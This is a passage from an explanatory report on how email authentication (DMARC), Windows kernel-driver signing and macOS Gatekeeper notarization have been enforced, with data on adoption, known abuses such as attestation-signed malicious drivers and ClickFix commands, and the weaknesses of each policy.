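Sixteen services checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another fifteen checked SPF or DKIM but not DMARC, and four checked nothing. Hu and Wang found that the first two groups let almost the same share of forgeries into the inbox, 39.0% and 39.3%, and concluded that the DMARC check had a relatively minor effect. That is too pessimistic, because two thirds of the forgeries used domains that had not asked for rejection, and there DMARC gave a receiver nothing to enforce. Averaging the rates that Hu and Wang list for each service separates the cases:

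| Share of forgeries that reached the inbox | Domains with no entries | Domains with no strict policy | Domains that asked for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 services that checked DMARC | 60% | 45% | 13% |
| 15 services that checked only SPF or DKIM | About 50% | 37% | 28% |
| 4 services that checked nothing | 94% | 95% | 94% |

Where the domain owner had asked for rejection, the services that checked DMARC let in less than half as many forgeries as those that checked only SPF or DKIM. The services differ in other ways, such as the quality of their spam filters, so DMARC may not explain the whole gap. But Gmail's results also suggest that DMARC made a difference. Gmail put 93% of the forgeries from the first group of domains in the inbox, 66% from the second and none from the third.

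The 13% comes from six of the sixteen services. The other ten, which included Gmail, Yahoo, AOL and iCloud, kept every forgery of a p=reject domain out of the inbox. Fastmail delivered 64% of these forgeries and the Chinese service 163.com delivered 47%, although both looked up the policy. Hu and Wang attribute this to providers treating the policy as a suggestion. They counted messages sent to the spam folder together with messages the server refused, so even the ten strict services may not have rejected every forgery as the domain owner asked.

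A provider that delivers doubtful mail can warn the reader, but only nine of the 35 services showed any warning. The researchers ran a phishing experiment to measure how much a warning helps, and its 488 participants learned the true purpose only afterwards. Of those who opened the forged message, 48.9% clicked its link when there was no warning and 37.2% did when there was one.

Domain owners also made few requests for rejection. In January 2018, 44.9% of the million most popular domains had a valid SPF entry, but only 5.1% had a valid DMARC entry and 0.6% had one that requested rejection. Even a receiver that followed every DMARC request therefore had no instruction to reject mail forged in the name of most domains.

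Hu and Wang's sixteen services were 46% of their sample. Deccio and colleagues (2021), whom Ashiq and colleagues cite, tested a larger sample of about 26,000 mail domains and found that 54% checked DMARC. The two samples are too different to show a trend, and Fastmail's results showed that a receiver can check DMARC and still deliver a message that fails.

### Reports that nobody reads

Domain owners need the reports before they can safely move from p=none to p=reject. To examine whether owners receive them, Ashiq and colleagues took regular snapshots through 2022 of the DMARC entries of every domain registered under .com, .net, .org and .se. In January 2023, 6.6% of the .com domains that were set up for mail had a DMARC entry. Across all four top-level domains, about half of the domains with an entry did not ask for reports. An owner who publishes p=none without asking for reports gains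 nothing, because the policy stops no mail and the owner learns nothing.

About 70% of the domains that did ask for reports had them sent to another domain, usually one owned by a company that analyses them. The other domain must publish an entry confirming that it accepts the reports, because otherwise anybody could direct a flood of them at a stranger. This confirmation was missing for 26% of the records with an outside address, and a receiver that follows the recommendation sends no report then.

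Many receivers did not follow it. The researchers bought accounts with seven large mail-hosting providers, sent them test messages from a domain under their own control, and varied its DMARC entry. Four of the seven, including Google and Yahoo, sent reports to outside addresses without checking for consent. An attacker could exploit this by listing 50 addresses at a victim's server in his own DMARC entry and sending Yahoo one short message of about 200 bytes. Yahoo would send a report of 4,626 bytes to each address:

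50 × 4,626 ÷ 200 ≈ 1,150

So the victim would receive roughly 1,150 times as much data as the attacker had sent. When the researchers disclosed the problem, Google gave it a low priority and Yahoo dismissed it as non-critical.

Receivers choose whether to send reports, just as they choose whether to reject mail. Of the 63 mail operators who answered this part of the researchers' survey, 26 sent reports. The sample was small and drawn from specialist mailing lists, whose members probably care more about DMARC than most administrators do.

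### An order to publish p=reject

Few domain owners asked for rejection voluntarily, but the US government could order its agencies to. On 16 October 2017, DHS issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 18-01, which civilian federal agencies had to obey. Agencies had 30 days to submit a plan and 90 days to publish at least p=none with a reporting address. Within a year, they had to publish p=reject for every domain they had registered and every host that sent mail. That included domains that send no mail, since a forger can use those too. DHS also wanted a copy of the reports and a progress update from each agency every 30 days.

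DMARC records are public, so outsiders could track the agencies' progress. Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), a post from the email security company Agari, reports that about 18% of federal domains had DMARC in October 2017 and under 10% had a reject policy. The share with DMARC rose to 34% in November and 47% in December, according to eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies*. At the October 2018 deadline it was 85%, and SecurityWeek (2018) reported that 851 of the 1,144 domains Agari monitored, or 74%, had a reject policy.

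SecurityWeek reported that two other email security companies, Valimail and Proofpoint, also found significant progress and many agencies that had missed the deadline. All three companies had reason to publicise the order, but anyone can look up the entries they counted. Agari found that about a quarter of the domains were late. Federal domains were still far ahead of the million most popular domains, whose owners had asked for rejection on 0.6% of them nine months earlier.

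This order was also easier to supervise than some others because DMARC entries are public. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) that DHS did not consistently verify what agencies reported about their compliance with its directives. For BOD 18-01, DHS planned to track progress with its own scans, which would show if a policy an agency claimed to have was missing.

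The effect seems to have lasted. MeriTalk later reported a Valimail count in which 79% of federal agencies had DMARC entries and 93% of those asked for quarantine or rejection. Valimail put the comparable private-sector figure at about 30%.

The order did not require agencies to check incoming mail against other domains' policies, though DHS strongly recommended it. An agency could therefore comply fully and still accept a forged message in another agency's name.

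## 2015 to 2026: Microsoft becomes the only signer of new Windows drivers

Microsoft can enforce a driver-signing policy on its own because it writes the check that every Windows machine runs, whereas an email policy works only if thousands of independent servers choose to act on it. Under cross-signing, however, Microsoft had left commercial CAs to issue the signing certificates. In April 2015 it announced that, once Windows 10 came out that summer, every new kernel driver would need a signature from Microsoft itself.

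Windows did not enforce the requirement for more than a year. Microsoft (2016) acknowledged that it had "remained only a policy statement" and attributed this to technical problems and an industry that was not ready. Enforcement began with Windows 10 version 1607 in August 2016. OSR's *Driver Signing Details Emerge* (2016), written for driver developers, summarized the rule as a requirement that Microsoft sign new drivers and treated everything else as an exception.

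### Two routes to Microsoft's signature

A publisher that wants the signature must first register with Microsoft using an extended validation certificate, which a CA sells only after stricter identity checks than usual. Microsoft uses the certificate to identify who is submitting a driver. Windows does not specifically require it when loading the driver on a user's machine.

The publisher then has two options:

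- For full certification, the publisher tests the driver with Microsoft's Hardware Lab Kit on each version of Windows that the driver supports, and submits the test logs with it. Microsoft scans the driver for malware and signs it.
- For attestation signing, the publisher submits its own declaration in place of laboratory results. Microsoft signs the driver after an automated scan.

Microsoft's *Driver Signing Policy* describes attestation signing as a way to test drivers on desktop versions of Windows 10, and tells publishers to submit test logs for finished products. But an ordinary user's machine accepts both kinds of signature. The difference between them became important once attackers also started applying for signatures.

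The new rule made stolen keys less useful. Stuxnet's makers could sign a driver as soon as they had Realtek's key, but on a machine fully covered by the 2016 rule, a thief with a newly issued key would still have to get the driver past Microsoft. The rule also applied to 32-bit machines, which were exempt under Vista. Since Windows 8, 32-bit Windows has required signed kernel drivers if Secure Boot is on. Secure Boot is a feature of the firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer, and it blocks startup software that lacks a trusted signature.

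### The legacy exemptions

Few machines were fully covered in 2016, because Microsoft had added four exemptions to avoid breaking computers that already worked.

| Exempt case | What Windows still accepted |
|---|---|
| The publisher's certificate dates from before 29 July 2015 | Cross-signed drivers, even on a new machine with Secure Boot on |
| The owner upgraded the machine from an earlier version of Windows | Cross-signed drivers with older or newer certificates |
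| Secure Boot is off | Cross-signed drivers with older or newer certificates |
| The driver loads during startup | The driver loaded, and Windows removed it afterwards |

The last exemption kept machines from failing to start, and Microsoft said future versions would block the drivers it covered too. OSR also reported a setting, meant for testing, that let cross-signed drivers load even with Secure Boot on.

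Version 1607 reached most existing Windows 10 machines as an upgrade, so at first the rule applied mainly to computers that people bought or reinstalled afterwards. The exemption for upgraded machines shrank as people replaced them, much as the exemption for 32-bit machines had. The exemption for old certificates did not shrink, because it also covered new computers and had no end date.

Nearly all certificates from before the cutoff had expired within a few years, but signatures dated before a certificate's expiry remain valid. In July 2023 Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported that attackers were signing new malicious drivers with old certificates whose private keys had leaked, and using tools to falsify the signing date. Windows loaded these drivers because they appeared to be old. Microsoft blocked the certificates that Talos had identified, but it could not tell from a signature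 alone whether a driver signed with another old certificate had been signed in 2014 or the previous week.

The exemption for machines with Secure Boot off was less useful to remote attackers, because turning Secure Boot off usually takes a person at the keyboard. But many owners had turned it off themselves or never turned it on, and their machines accepted drivers signed with a recently stolen certificate.

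### Malicious drivers with Microsoft's signature

Attackers could also apply to Microsoft for a signature, as any publisher does. In June 2021 Karsten Hahn, an analyst at the German antivirus company G Data, reported that a driver called Netfilter had a valid Microsoft signature although it redirected users' internet traffic to an address in China. Microsoft confirmed that a publisher had submitted the driver through the ordinary process. It suspended the publisher's account and said it had seen no evidence that anyone had stolen its signing certificate. It believed the publisher was targeting online gaming in China, where the driver let players disguise their location.

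Microsoft disclosed a more serious case in December 2022. The security companies Mandiant, SentinelOne and Sophos had told it in October that intruders were using Microsoft-signed drivers to shut down security software on machines they had already broken into. Some of these intrusions involved ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft found that several developer accounts had submitted malicious drivers to get them signed. Mandiant traced such signatures to attestation signing, which did not require laboratory results.

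Microsoft suspended the accounts, but in July 2023 it issued another advisory about the same kind of abuse, after reports from Sophos, Trend Micro and Cisco. Sophos had found about a hundred malicious drivers signed by Microsoft. Microsoft again suspended accounts and released updates that made Windows distrust the drivers.

The security company Group-IB, which sells protection against such attacks, has counted more than 620 malicious drivers, 80 certificates and 60 developer accounts involved in these campaigns since 2020. The count includes more than Microsoft's mistakes, because attackers used the certificates for cross-signing and the accounts to obtain signatures from Microsoft. Still, the 60 accounts show that Netfilter was not an isolated lapse.

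An automated scan is poorly suited to catching such drivers. A driver that shuts down other programs may belong to a security product or a ransomware gang, and the code can look much the same. The attacker also chooses what to submit and can try again from a new account. But central signing gave Microsoft one advantage over the CAs, because Microsoft receives every driver it signs. When somebody reports a malicious driver, Microsoft can look through everything else the same account has submitted. A CA under the old system never saw the drivers and could only revoke the certificate.

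### Suspended accounts in 2026

Microsoft introduced stricter identity checks, the obvious answer to fraudulent accounts. From 16 October 2025, it required all partners in its hardware program to complete verification if they had not done so since April 2024, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft terminates developer accounts*. CPO Magazine's *Microsoft bans developer accounts of high profile open source projects* quotes the rule under which accounts that failed verification lost the right to submit drivers.

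In spring 2026 the developers of several well-known programs were locked out of their accounts with Microsoft. The programs included VeraCrypt, which encrypts disks, and WireGuard and Windscribe, which provide private internet connections. VeraCrypt's developer, Mounir Idrassi, complained that he had received no notification. heise online's *VeraCrypt and WireGuard* explains that without an account the developers could not get Windows drivers signed and therefore could not ship updates. If someone had found a serious flaw in VeraCrypt during the lockout, Idrassi could have fixed it but could not have delivered the fix to Windows users.

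Windscribe said it had tried to resolve the matter for over a month and described Microsoft's support as "non-existent." Complaints spread on social media, and Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, joined in. Pavan Davuluri, the executive in charge of Windows, then said that Microsoft was working on the problem and had contacted VeraCrypt and WireGuard. Windows Central concluded that Microsoft had not deliberately blocked anyone.

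Under cross-signing, a developer who had a dispute with one CA could go to another. Since 2016 developers have had no alternative to Microsoft, so an error in its paperwork can have the same effect on a publisher as a finding of malware. These developers had enough users to make the error public. A small manufacturer with the same problem would probably have waited longer.

### Honest drivers with dangerous flaws

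The other main method of attack requires no fraud. An attacker who has gained administrator rights installs a genuine but flawed driver from a reputable company and uses the known flaw to control the kernel. Security researchers call this "bring your own vulnerable driver." Attackers need the driver because Windows protects antivirus programs even from administrators, but a program that controls the kernel can shut them down.

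The technique was once used mostly by state hackers and professional security testers. Ransomware gangs now use it routinely before they encrypt anything, according to Help Net Security's *Elastic Defend now covers 800+ vulnerable drivers* (2026). One driver they used came from the antivirus company Avast, which made it to remove rootkits. Because Avast had designed it to stop stubborn malicious programs, it could also stop protected security software. Attackers used it with the Cuba ransomware and in a separate campaign called GHOSTENGINE.

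In a larger study of the practice, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, researchers examined 8,779 malware samples that used 773 different signed drivers. Those drivers are not all necessarily dangerous, because malware can load a signed driver for harmless reasons. But the researchers reported seven drivers as vulnerable for the first time, which shows that attackers can get hold of flawed drivers before defenders have listed them.

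Checking signatures and vetting publishers more closely don't help here, because the publisher is honest, the signature is genuine and nobody has altered the file. Laboratory tests mainly check that a driver works with the hardware and with Windows, rather than whether an attacker could misuse it. Full certification therefore makes a flawed driver somewhat less likely but doesn't rule one out.

### The blocklist and its delay

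Microsoft's remedy is the vulnerable driver blocklist, a list of drivers that Windows refuses to load despite their valid signatures. Security researchers can report suspected vulnerable drivers to Microsoft, which confirms the flaw and adds the driver to the list. The list can block only the flawed versions of a driver, so a repaired version still loads.

At first, relatively few computers used the blocklist. In December 2021, Microsoft (2021) said that Windows Update delivered it by default to machines sold as "Secured-core," machines with Memory Integrity protection turned on, and machines in the restricted S mode of Windows 10. Businesses could also use a separate rule against vulnerable drivers, with a setting that let the user override the block. With the 2022 edition of Windows 11, Microsoft turned the blocklist on by default for all devices.

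Meanwhile, updates to the list had not been reaching older systems. In 2022 the security researcher Will Dormann found that the list on fully updated Windows 10 machines dated from 2019, and Microsoft acknowledged a gap in distributing it across Windows versions. Owners could therefore have had the protection turned on for three years without receiving any new entries.

Even when delivery works, a driver's entry can take a long time to appear. The driver psmounterex.sys lets backup programs open a saved copy of a disk as if it were a real disk. Its flaw has a 2023 number in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws. Windows began to block the driver only with the updates of 14 April 2026, according to Microsoft's *April 2026 Windows security updates introduce protections to known vulnerable kernel drivers*. The flaw was public for more than two years before that, while the driver's signature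 remained valid.

Some backup programs could then no longer open their own backups. They could often still create new ones, so users might not notice the problem until they tried to restore a file. Microsoft said the driver would stay on the list and advised people to update their backup software. This probably explains much of the delay, because each entry like this disables a working feature for people who haven't been attacked, and they are likely to blame Windows.

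Microsoft can move much faster when a block helps the user immediately. In August 2026, a driver called inpoutx64 caused trouble for people who played the game ARC Raiders. Microsoft made Windows refuse the driver on machines that also had the game, which allowed the game to start. A Microsoft notice copied into the forum thread *Odd Microsoft Windows Application Compatibility Fix Database* said that the block might take up to 24 hours to reach every affected device not managed by a company IT department. Delivery time therefore cannot explain most of the two-year wait for psmounterex.sys.

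Security companies try to fill the gap with their own lists. Elastic had rules for 65 vulnerable drivers in 2023 and now covers more than 800. It draws on Microsoft's blocklist, the public catalogue LOLDrivers and the file-scanning service VirusTotal, because none of the three is complete. Help Net Security notes that attackers learn of a flawed driver on the day it becomes public, while security products may not cover it until their next release. Elastic now sends new rules without waiting for a release. But an attacker needs only one driver not yet on the list, and Microsoft's *Raising the bar together. Introducing the Driver Quality Initiative at WinHEC 2026* (2026) puts the number of driver families in active use in the tens of thousands.

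Microsoft now also rejects driver submissions at signing if they contain a file already known to cause problems, according to a company post from September 2026, copied on a forum as *WinHEC Driver Quality Initiative updates for Windows 11*. It used to catch such files only later, before publication. The company was also preparing to use Windows Update to return machines with a bad driver to an earlier, working version. That would soften the usual effect of a block, which is that the device stops working.

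### The Windows Driver Policy of April 2026

By 2026 the exemption for cross-signed drivers was almost ten years old. Microsoft had ended the cross-signing program in 2021 and every certificate in it had expired, but Windows still trusted the drivers. In March, Waxman (2026) announced for Microsoft in *Advancing Windows driver security* that Windows would stop trusting them. He cited unexamined code and stolen keys, both long-standing weaknesses of cross-signing.

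The new rule covers Windows Server 2025 and versions 24H2, 25H2 and 26H1 of Windows 11, and Microsoft plans to include it in all later versions. Each machine goes through the following steps by itself.

1. The update of April 2026 starts the policy in what Microsoft calls evaluation mode. This is an audit mode.
2. Whenever a kernel driver loads, Windows checks whether Microsoft has signed it through its certification program or has put it on an allow list of older drivers. If neither is true, Windows records the fact in an event log and loads the driver anyway.
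3. Windows counts the hours the machine has run and the number of restarts. At first the machine needed 100 hours and three restarts, or two restarts for a server. Waxman later amended the post to say that the update of 9 June raised the hours from 100 to 250.
4. If a driver that would fail the check loads during this time, both counters go back to zero.
5. Once the machine has enough hours and restarts without such a driver, Windows switches to enforcement. It refuses failing drivers from then on and shows the user a message when it does so.

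The allow list keeps the most common old devices working. Microsoft compiled it from two years of data on billions of driver loads, and describes the entries as widely used and reputable. This favours large publishers, because a driver with two thousand users hardly appears in such data compared with one that has ten million, however careful its author is.

This exemption depends on which drivers the machine actually loads, whereas the main exemptions of 2016 depended on the certificate's date, the machine's history or its Secure Boot setting. Microsoft can therefore start refusing old drivers on computers where it expects nobody to notice, without first persuading every manufacturer to replace them. It also means that the version of Windows alone isn't enough to tell whether a computer would refuse a given driver.

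The policy deals with some of the failures described above and leaves others as they were.

| Driver | Before April 2026 | On a machine that has reached enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| New malicious driver with an old certificate and a false date | Loads | Windows refuses it |
| Flawed driver that a publisher cross-signed years ago | Loads unless it is on the blocklist | Windows refuses it unless it is on the allow list |
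| Malicious driver that Microsoft signed | Loads until Microsoft withdraws trust | The same |
| Flawed driver that Microsoft signed | Loads unless it is on the blocklist | The same |

The first two rows show a substantial gain, because attackers have had many old cross-signed drivers to choose from. In the other two, the outcome still depends entirely on Microsoft's examination of the driver before signing and on how quickly it reacts afterwards.

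### A machine that never reaches enforcement

Suppose a laboratory PC uses an old measuring instrument. The instrument's manufacturer cross-signed its driver in 2013 and has since closed, and the driver is not on the allow list. Every Monday a technician plugs in the instrument, and Windows loads the driver. The PC runs for 40 hours a week and restarts each morning.

When the driver loads on the first Monday, Windows records that it would have refused it and resets both counters to zero. By the following Monday, the PC has run for 40 hours and restarted several times, which is enough restarts but 210 hours too few. The technician then plugs in the instrument and the count starts again, a cycle that can continue for years.

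Leaving the PC on all the time would not change the outcome. The present rule requires more hours than the 168 in a week, so any driver that loads once a week keeps its machine in evaluation permanently. Under the original rule, a PC that never slept could have reached the 100-hour threshold in just over four days and, with three restarts in that time, would have blocked the instrument's driver the next Monday.

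The same arithmetic gives the longest gap between uses that keeps a machine in evaluation, assuming that the restarts are not the obstacle:

| Machine | Time to reach 100 hours | Time to reach 250 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Always on | 4.2 days | 10.4 days |
| On for 40 hours a week | 2.5 weeks | 6.3 weeks |
| On for 10 hours a week | 10 weeks | 25 weeks |

Under the lower threshold, an office PC with a scanner that somebody uses once a month would have reached enforcement, and the scanner would have stopped working. Raising the threshold prevented this for people with old equipment, but it also left more machines without enforcement. For servers, the restarts may matter more than the hours. A server that restarts only for monthly updates needs about two months to reach two restarts, however many hours it runs.

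Keeping the instrument working leaves the laboratory's PC much less secure, because evaluation mode applies to the whole machine. Windows continues to load not just the instrument's driver but every validly cross-signed driver that the blocklist doesn't stop, including any that an intruder brings. An intruder's driver also resets the counters, as the instrument's does, because Windows cannot distinguish the driver the owner wanted from the one the intruder added.

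A device that people use very rarely has the opposite problem. If the technician leaves the instrument in a cupboard for two months, the PC runs for about 320 hours without it, and Windows switches to enforcement. When the technician next plugs it in, Windows blocks the driver. The earlier warnings went only to an event log, which most people never open, and the last one may have been months old. An audit mode is supposed to find such cases before enforcement begins. It did detect this driver, but Windows no longer took that into account when it made the switch.

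### Overrides and how to switch the policy off

Some organisations write drivers for their own use and cannot or will not send them to Microsoft. Waxman describes an override for these organisations that uses the Secure Boot keys. Each PC's firmware holds a Platform Key, which belongs to whoever controls the machine's Secure Boot settings, and one or more Key Exchange Keys, whose holders may change the lists of trusted software. An organisation that controls one of these keys can sign a policy naming additional signers, and its machines will then accept drivers signed by them.

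The requirement limits the exception to machines the organisation controls. On a typical PC, the manufacturer and Microsoft hold these keys, so a criminal cannot write such a policy and have it work on a stranger's computer. For the same reason, most people with an old printer cannot use the override. Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* confirms that they cannot allow a single driver. They can ask the publisher for a newly signed version or turn the whole policy off.

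Microsoft used to make the policy deliberately hard to turn off. Windows stored the policy in a part of the disk that it reads during startup and protected it there. The owner had to disable Secure Boot in the firmware menu, remove the policy files by hand, restart, and enable Secure Boot again. Microsoft explained in an earlier version of its help page that this was to ensure that "malicious software running as admin cannot tamper with the feature."

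That protection lasted about three months. Since the July 2026 update, an administrator can remove the policy from within Windows with one command. The change takes effect at the next restart, and Secure Boot stays on throughout. This is much better for the owner of a blocked device, because a mistake in the firmware settings can leave a computer unable to start.

It also weakens the policy against the attackers it was meant to stop. People who bring a vulnerable driver to a machine normally have administrator rights already, as Microsoft observed about the intrusions it disclosed in 2022. Getting past the policy now takes them a command and a restart instead of a visit to the firmware menu. The restart still takes time and may interrupt the attacker's access, and on a server somebody may notice it. The policy also still applies to malware that does not check for it.

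### What broke after April

Early reports predicted problems mainly for old hardware. Techzine's *Microsoft is blocking legacy Windows drivers*, which drew on reporting by The Register, warned in March that some devices might stop working, especially those whose manufacturers no longer issued updates.

Small software companies that were still in business also had trouble. Resplendence makes Windows diagnostic tools, including LatencyMon, which people use to find out why their sound stutters. Resplendence's *LatencyMon, WhySoSlow and SanityCheck drivers blocked by new Windows policy*, last updated in June 2026, says that the policy was affecting a growing number of computers. Microsoft had not approved the company's first request to add its drivers to the allow list. Resplendence was also enrolling in the hardware program to get the drivers signed in the normal way, and expected this to take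 several more weeks.

The evaluation tends to miss programs like LatencyMon. People run it when something goes wrong and then don't use it again for months, which gives the typical machine plenty of time to switch to enforcement between uses. The publisher was willing to comply, but its customers' machines started blocking the drivers before it could finish enrolling. The developers of VeraCrypt and WireGuard had at least held accounts before, whereas a publisher that had relied on cross-signing for fifteen years had to enroll from scratch.

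Microsoft does not appear to have published how many computers now enforce the policy, though it may well have a figure, because each blocked driver generates diagnostic data for the company to review. A count of blocked drivers would not give the total, since a PC that never tries to load an old driver enforces the policy without blocking anything. Judging by the rules, the share is probably highest among newer PCs with common hardware. Machines that regularly use old equipment will probably remain in evaluation, and reinstalling Windows returns a machine to it.

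Microsoft is also tightening a related protection, Memory Integrity, which checks kernel code in an isolated environment so that a program that has taken over part of the kernel cannot easily interfere with the check. *Windows 11 dobija strožu zaštitu*, from the Bosnian news site Mondo, reports that Microsoft set 13 October 2026 as the date to begin turning it on for more Windows 11 machines, including some upgraded from Windows 10 with the feature off. Some old drivers cannot run under it, including those for older Logitech webcams and an Intel tool for adjusting processors, according to Mondo. Here too, Windows looks for incompatible drivers before it turns the feature on, and it leaves the feature off if the user has chosen that. But a device plugged in later may still fail.

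In the long run, Microsoft wants fewer outside drivers in the kernel. At its hardware conference in Taipei in May 2026, it said it was helping manufacturers move their drivers out of the kernel or replace them with standard ones that Microsoft writes. The Windows Driver Policy does not apply to drivers outside the kernel, and a flaw in one does not by itself give an attacker control of the whole machine.

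## From 2012: Apple's signing and notarization checks

In 2012 Apple introduced Gatekeeper, which checks the ordinary apps that people download to their Macs from the web. Apple both writes this check and issues the only developer certificates that macOS recognises. It has been the only issuer from the start, whereas Microsoft took ten years to become the only signer of new Windows drivers. Gatekeeper also affects many more publishers than a rule about drivers does, because it covers ordinary apps.

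### From the developer to the first launch

Suppose Mia sells a note-taking app from her own website.

1. Mia joins Apple's developer program and receives a Developer ID certificate, which identifies her. She signs the app with the matching private key.
2. She uploads the signed app to Apple for notarization. Apple scans it automatically for known malware and, if it finds none, issues a ticket for that exact version.
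3. She "staples" the ticket, which means that she attaches it to the app she distributes. A Mac can then check the ticket without an internet connection. If a developer skips this step, the Mac looks for the ticket on Apple's servers.
4. A customer downloads the app. The browser adds a quarantine mark, a label that macOS stores with the file.
5. The customer opens the app for the first time. Gatekeeper finds the mark, checks the signature and the ticket, and either lets the app open or refuses it.

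Step 5 depends on the mark, and many files never get one. By default, an app does not mark the files it creates, according to *Gatekeeper*, a page on Howard Oakley's Mac website, The Eclectic Light Company. A setting inside each app controls marking, and browsers turn it on.

In The Eclectic Light Company's *How can you run code that hasn't been notarised?* (2026), Oakley tested how much the mark matters by altering three of his own apps and trying to open them on fresh copies of macOS 26. One app had a broken signature, another had no signature, and the third had an ad hoc signature. An ad hoc signature contains hashes of the code but no certificate, so it can reveal tampering but doesn't identify the signer.

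| Altered app | With the quarantine mark | With the mark, after Oakley allowed apps from "Anywhere" | Without the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken signature | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| No signature | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Ad hoc signature | Refused | Opened after he confirmed a warning | Opened with no warning |

Anyone can make an ad hoc signature for free, and an app signed this way opens without a warning if it has no mark. Apple allows this so that people can build programs and run them on their own Macs. Since November 2020, Macs with Apple's own processors have required a signature on all code, but an ad hoc one is enough.

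Oakley also recorded what macOS did when he opened the marked ad hoc app with "Anywhere" allowed. In about 0.4 seconds, it checked the signature, looked for a ticket on Apple's servers and ran a scan with XProtect, the antivirus program built into macOS. The online lookup took half that time. So macOS still runs the checks under the "Anywhere" setting, which only lets the owner open the app despite the result.

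Mia's app might get less scrutiny on the customer's Mac than Oakley's did. Apple's *Protecting against malware in macOS* says XProtect checks every app at first launch, but The Eclectic Light Company found that macOS 26 skips this scan for notarized apps. The Mac instead relies on the scan Apple made when Mia uploaded the app, which may have been months earlier. Apple says it also applies new detection rules to software it has already notarized, and can withdraw its approval if one matches.

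### Why developers complied

Apple tightened the rules gradually. It introduced code signing in 2007, and in 2012 Gatekeeper began to refuse downloaded apps that had no Developer ID signature. Apple added notarization in 2018, which was optional at first.

*Posts Tagged “Gatekeeper”*, an index on Mac developer Michael Tsai's blog, lists the next steps as dated headlines. In April 2019 Apple announced that new developers would have to notarize their apps starting with macOS 10.14.5. It planned to extend the rule to all developers with macOS 10.15 that autumn, but relaxed the requirements in September, and they took full effect only in February 2020. Apps that developers had signed before June 2019 kept working without a notarization ticket.

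By then developers had little reason not to notarize their apps. Every up-to-date Mac blocked apps without a ticket by default, so most new customers opening one would see a warning about malware. Notarization was also cheap. The Eclectic Light Company's *What’s happening with code signing and future macOS?* (2026) puts the subscription at $99 a year, including the certificate and unlimited notarizations. Under Microsoft's original plan for Vista, a certificate alone cost $500 a year.

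Oakley believes that the great majority of apps sold outside Apple's store now have both a Developer ID signature and a ticket, though a few still don't fit the process. The incentives are enough to explain this, but without a single deadline like Chrome's in 2018, it's hard to tell how much was due to the threat of refusal. The $99 annual fee is a real expense for someone who gives a small tool away.

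As with Windows drivers, a signed app keeps working after the developer's certificate expires. But an installer package's certificate must still be valid on the day of installation. According to The Eclectic Light Company, this still surprises developers and users, and some people get around it by setting the computer's clock back.

### Honest apps that Gatekeeper refused

In autumn 2025, a developer asked for help on Apple's forum in a thread titled *Malware warnings on properly notarized apps*. His testers had opened his app, Form, without trouble in August. When he returned to the project in October, they got a message that Apple "could not verify" that the app was free of malware. To open it, they had to allow it in the system settings and confirm with a password or fingerprint.

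The developer had signed the app and stapled a valid ticket to it, and it passed Apple's command-line Gatekeeper test. He had lost "many days" to the problem. Another forum member suspected a setting that app-building tools often turn on by default, which lets an app load code signed by other people. An Apple support engineer agreed that this was by far the most common cause.

If they were right, there was a reason for Gatekeeper's warning, since an attacker might be able to insert code into such an app. But users saw a message about possible malware, and it gave the developer no information about the setting. Another developer found that a test version of macOS 26.3 refused an installer that Apple had notarized, although the same Mac accepted the app when it came in a ZIP file.

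A mistaken revocation can do more damage, because it affects apps that customers already use. Tsai's index includes a headline from 4 August 2020, "Apple Remote-Kills Long-time Developer's Apps." A developer in that position can't go to another issuer, and VeraCrypt's author had the same problem with Microsoft in 2026.

### The Control-click shortcut

In 2018 a member of Apple's security team promised on stage that Apple would never prevent Mac users from running any code they wanted. Snell (2026), in *Apple escalates macOS defenses while honoring its open nature*, recalls the promise and argues that Apple has kept it while deliberately making unnotarized apps harder to open. To keep the promise, Apple must leave users a way to override the check, but it can choose how difficult the override is to use.

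For years, users could easily override a refusal by holding down the Control key, clicking the app and choosing Open. Apple announced in August 2024 that this would stop working in macOS Sequoia, released that September. Users would instead have to review the app on the Privacy & Security page of the system settings.

Two 9to5Mac articles disagreed about the change. *macOS Sequoia makes it harder to run apps that don’t follow Apple’s rules* (2024) called it a bit unnecessary, because the only people who knew the shortcut probably understood the risk. A week later, *Apple (finally) making it harder to override Gatekeeper is a telling move* (2024) described malware disguised as popular apps such as Slack and Notion, with instructions in the installation window to right-click and choose Open. The second article has the better argument, because a user doesn't need to know about an override if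 the attacker supplies the instructions.

Apple also made overrides easier for companies to monitor. Since Sequoia, security software can receive an event whenever a user bypasses Gatekeeper and send it to a central log, where the company's administrators can see that someone opened a refused app.

### Commands pasted into Terminal

Snell reports that most scammers gave up on the override once Apple made it awkward enough. They moved to Terminal, the Mac program in which users type commands. A web page claims to fix some problem with the computer and gives the visitor a long line of text to paste into Terminal. The line downloads and runs a program. Security researchers call this method ClickFix.

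Gatekeeper doesn't stop it because the victim never opens a downloaded app in the usual way. Terminal is part of macOS, and the command is only text. Files that a command downloads normally have no quarantine mark, so a program with an ad hoc signature can start just as Oakley's did.

Apple added a paste warning in macOS 26.4, in the spring of 2026. Adam Codega, quoted in *macOS 26.4 Paste Protection* (2026) on Tsai's blog, found that it checks which app the copied text came from, using a list of 74 apps, and ignores the content, so even "hello world" could set it off. Snell writes that macOS looks for particular strings in the text, but Codega's account is more convincing because he identified the mechanism and gave an example anyone can try.

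To avoid annoying experienced users, Apple does not show the warning to anyone who has opened Terminal in the past 30 days or has developer tools installed. A blogger who writes as Dr. Drang copied a command from his browser that downloads and runs a file, and he saw no warning. These exemptions may explain his result, but they also remove the warning for inexperienced users who happen to have opened Terminal recently.

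By April attackers were using Script Editor, another program that comes with macOS. The Eclectic Light Company's *Is malware protection changing?* (2026) describes a version from July in which the victim presses Command-R to run a script that downloads the malware. Oakley thinks people fall for this partly because search engines and AI assistants now routinely answer Mac questions with commands to paste.

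### Malware that Apple notarized

Other attackers get their malware notarized, so it passes Gatekeeper with a valid ticket. Tsai's blog reported notarized malware on 31 August 2020, about half a year after the full notarization requirement took effect, and reported more on 30 October. Attackers could still get malware approved two months after the first report.

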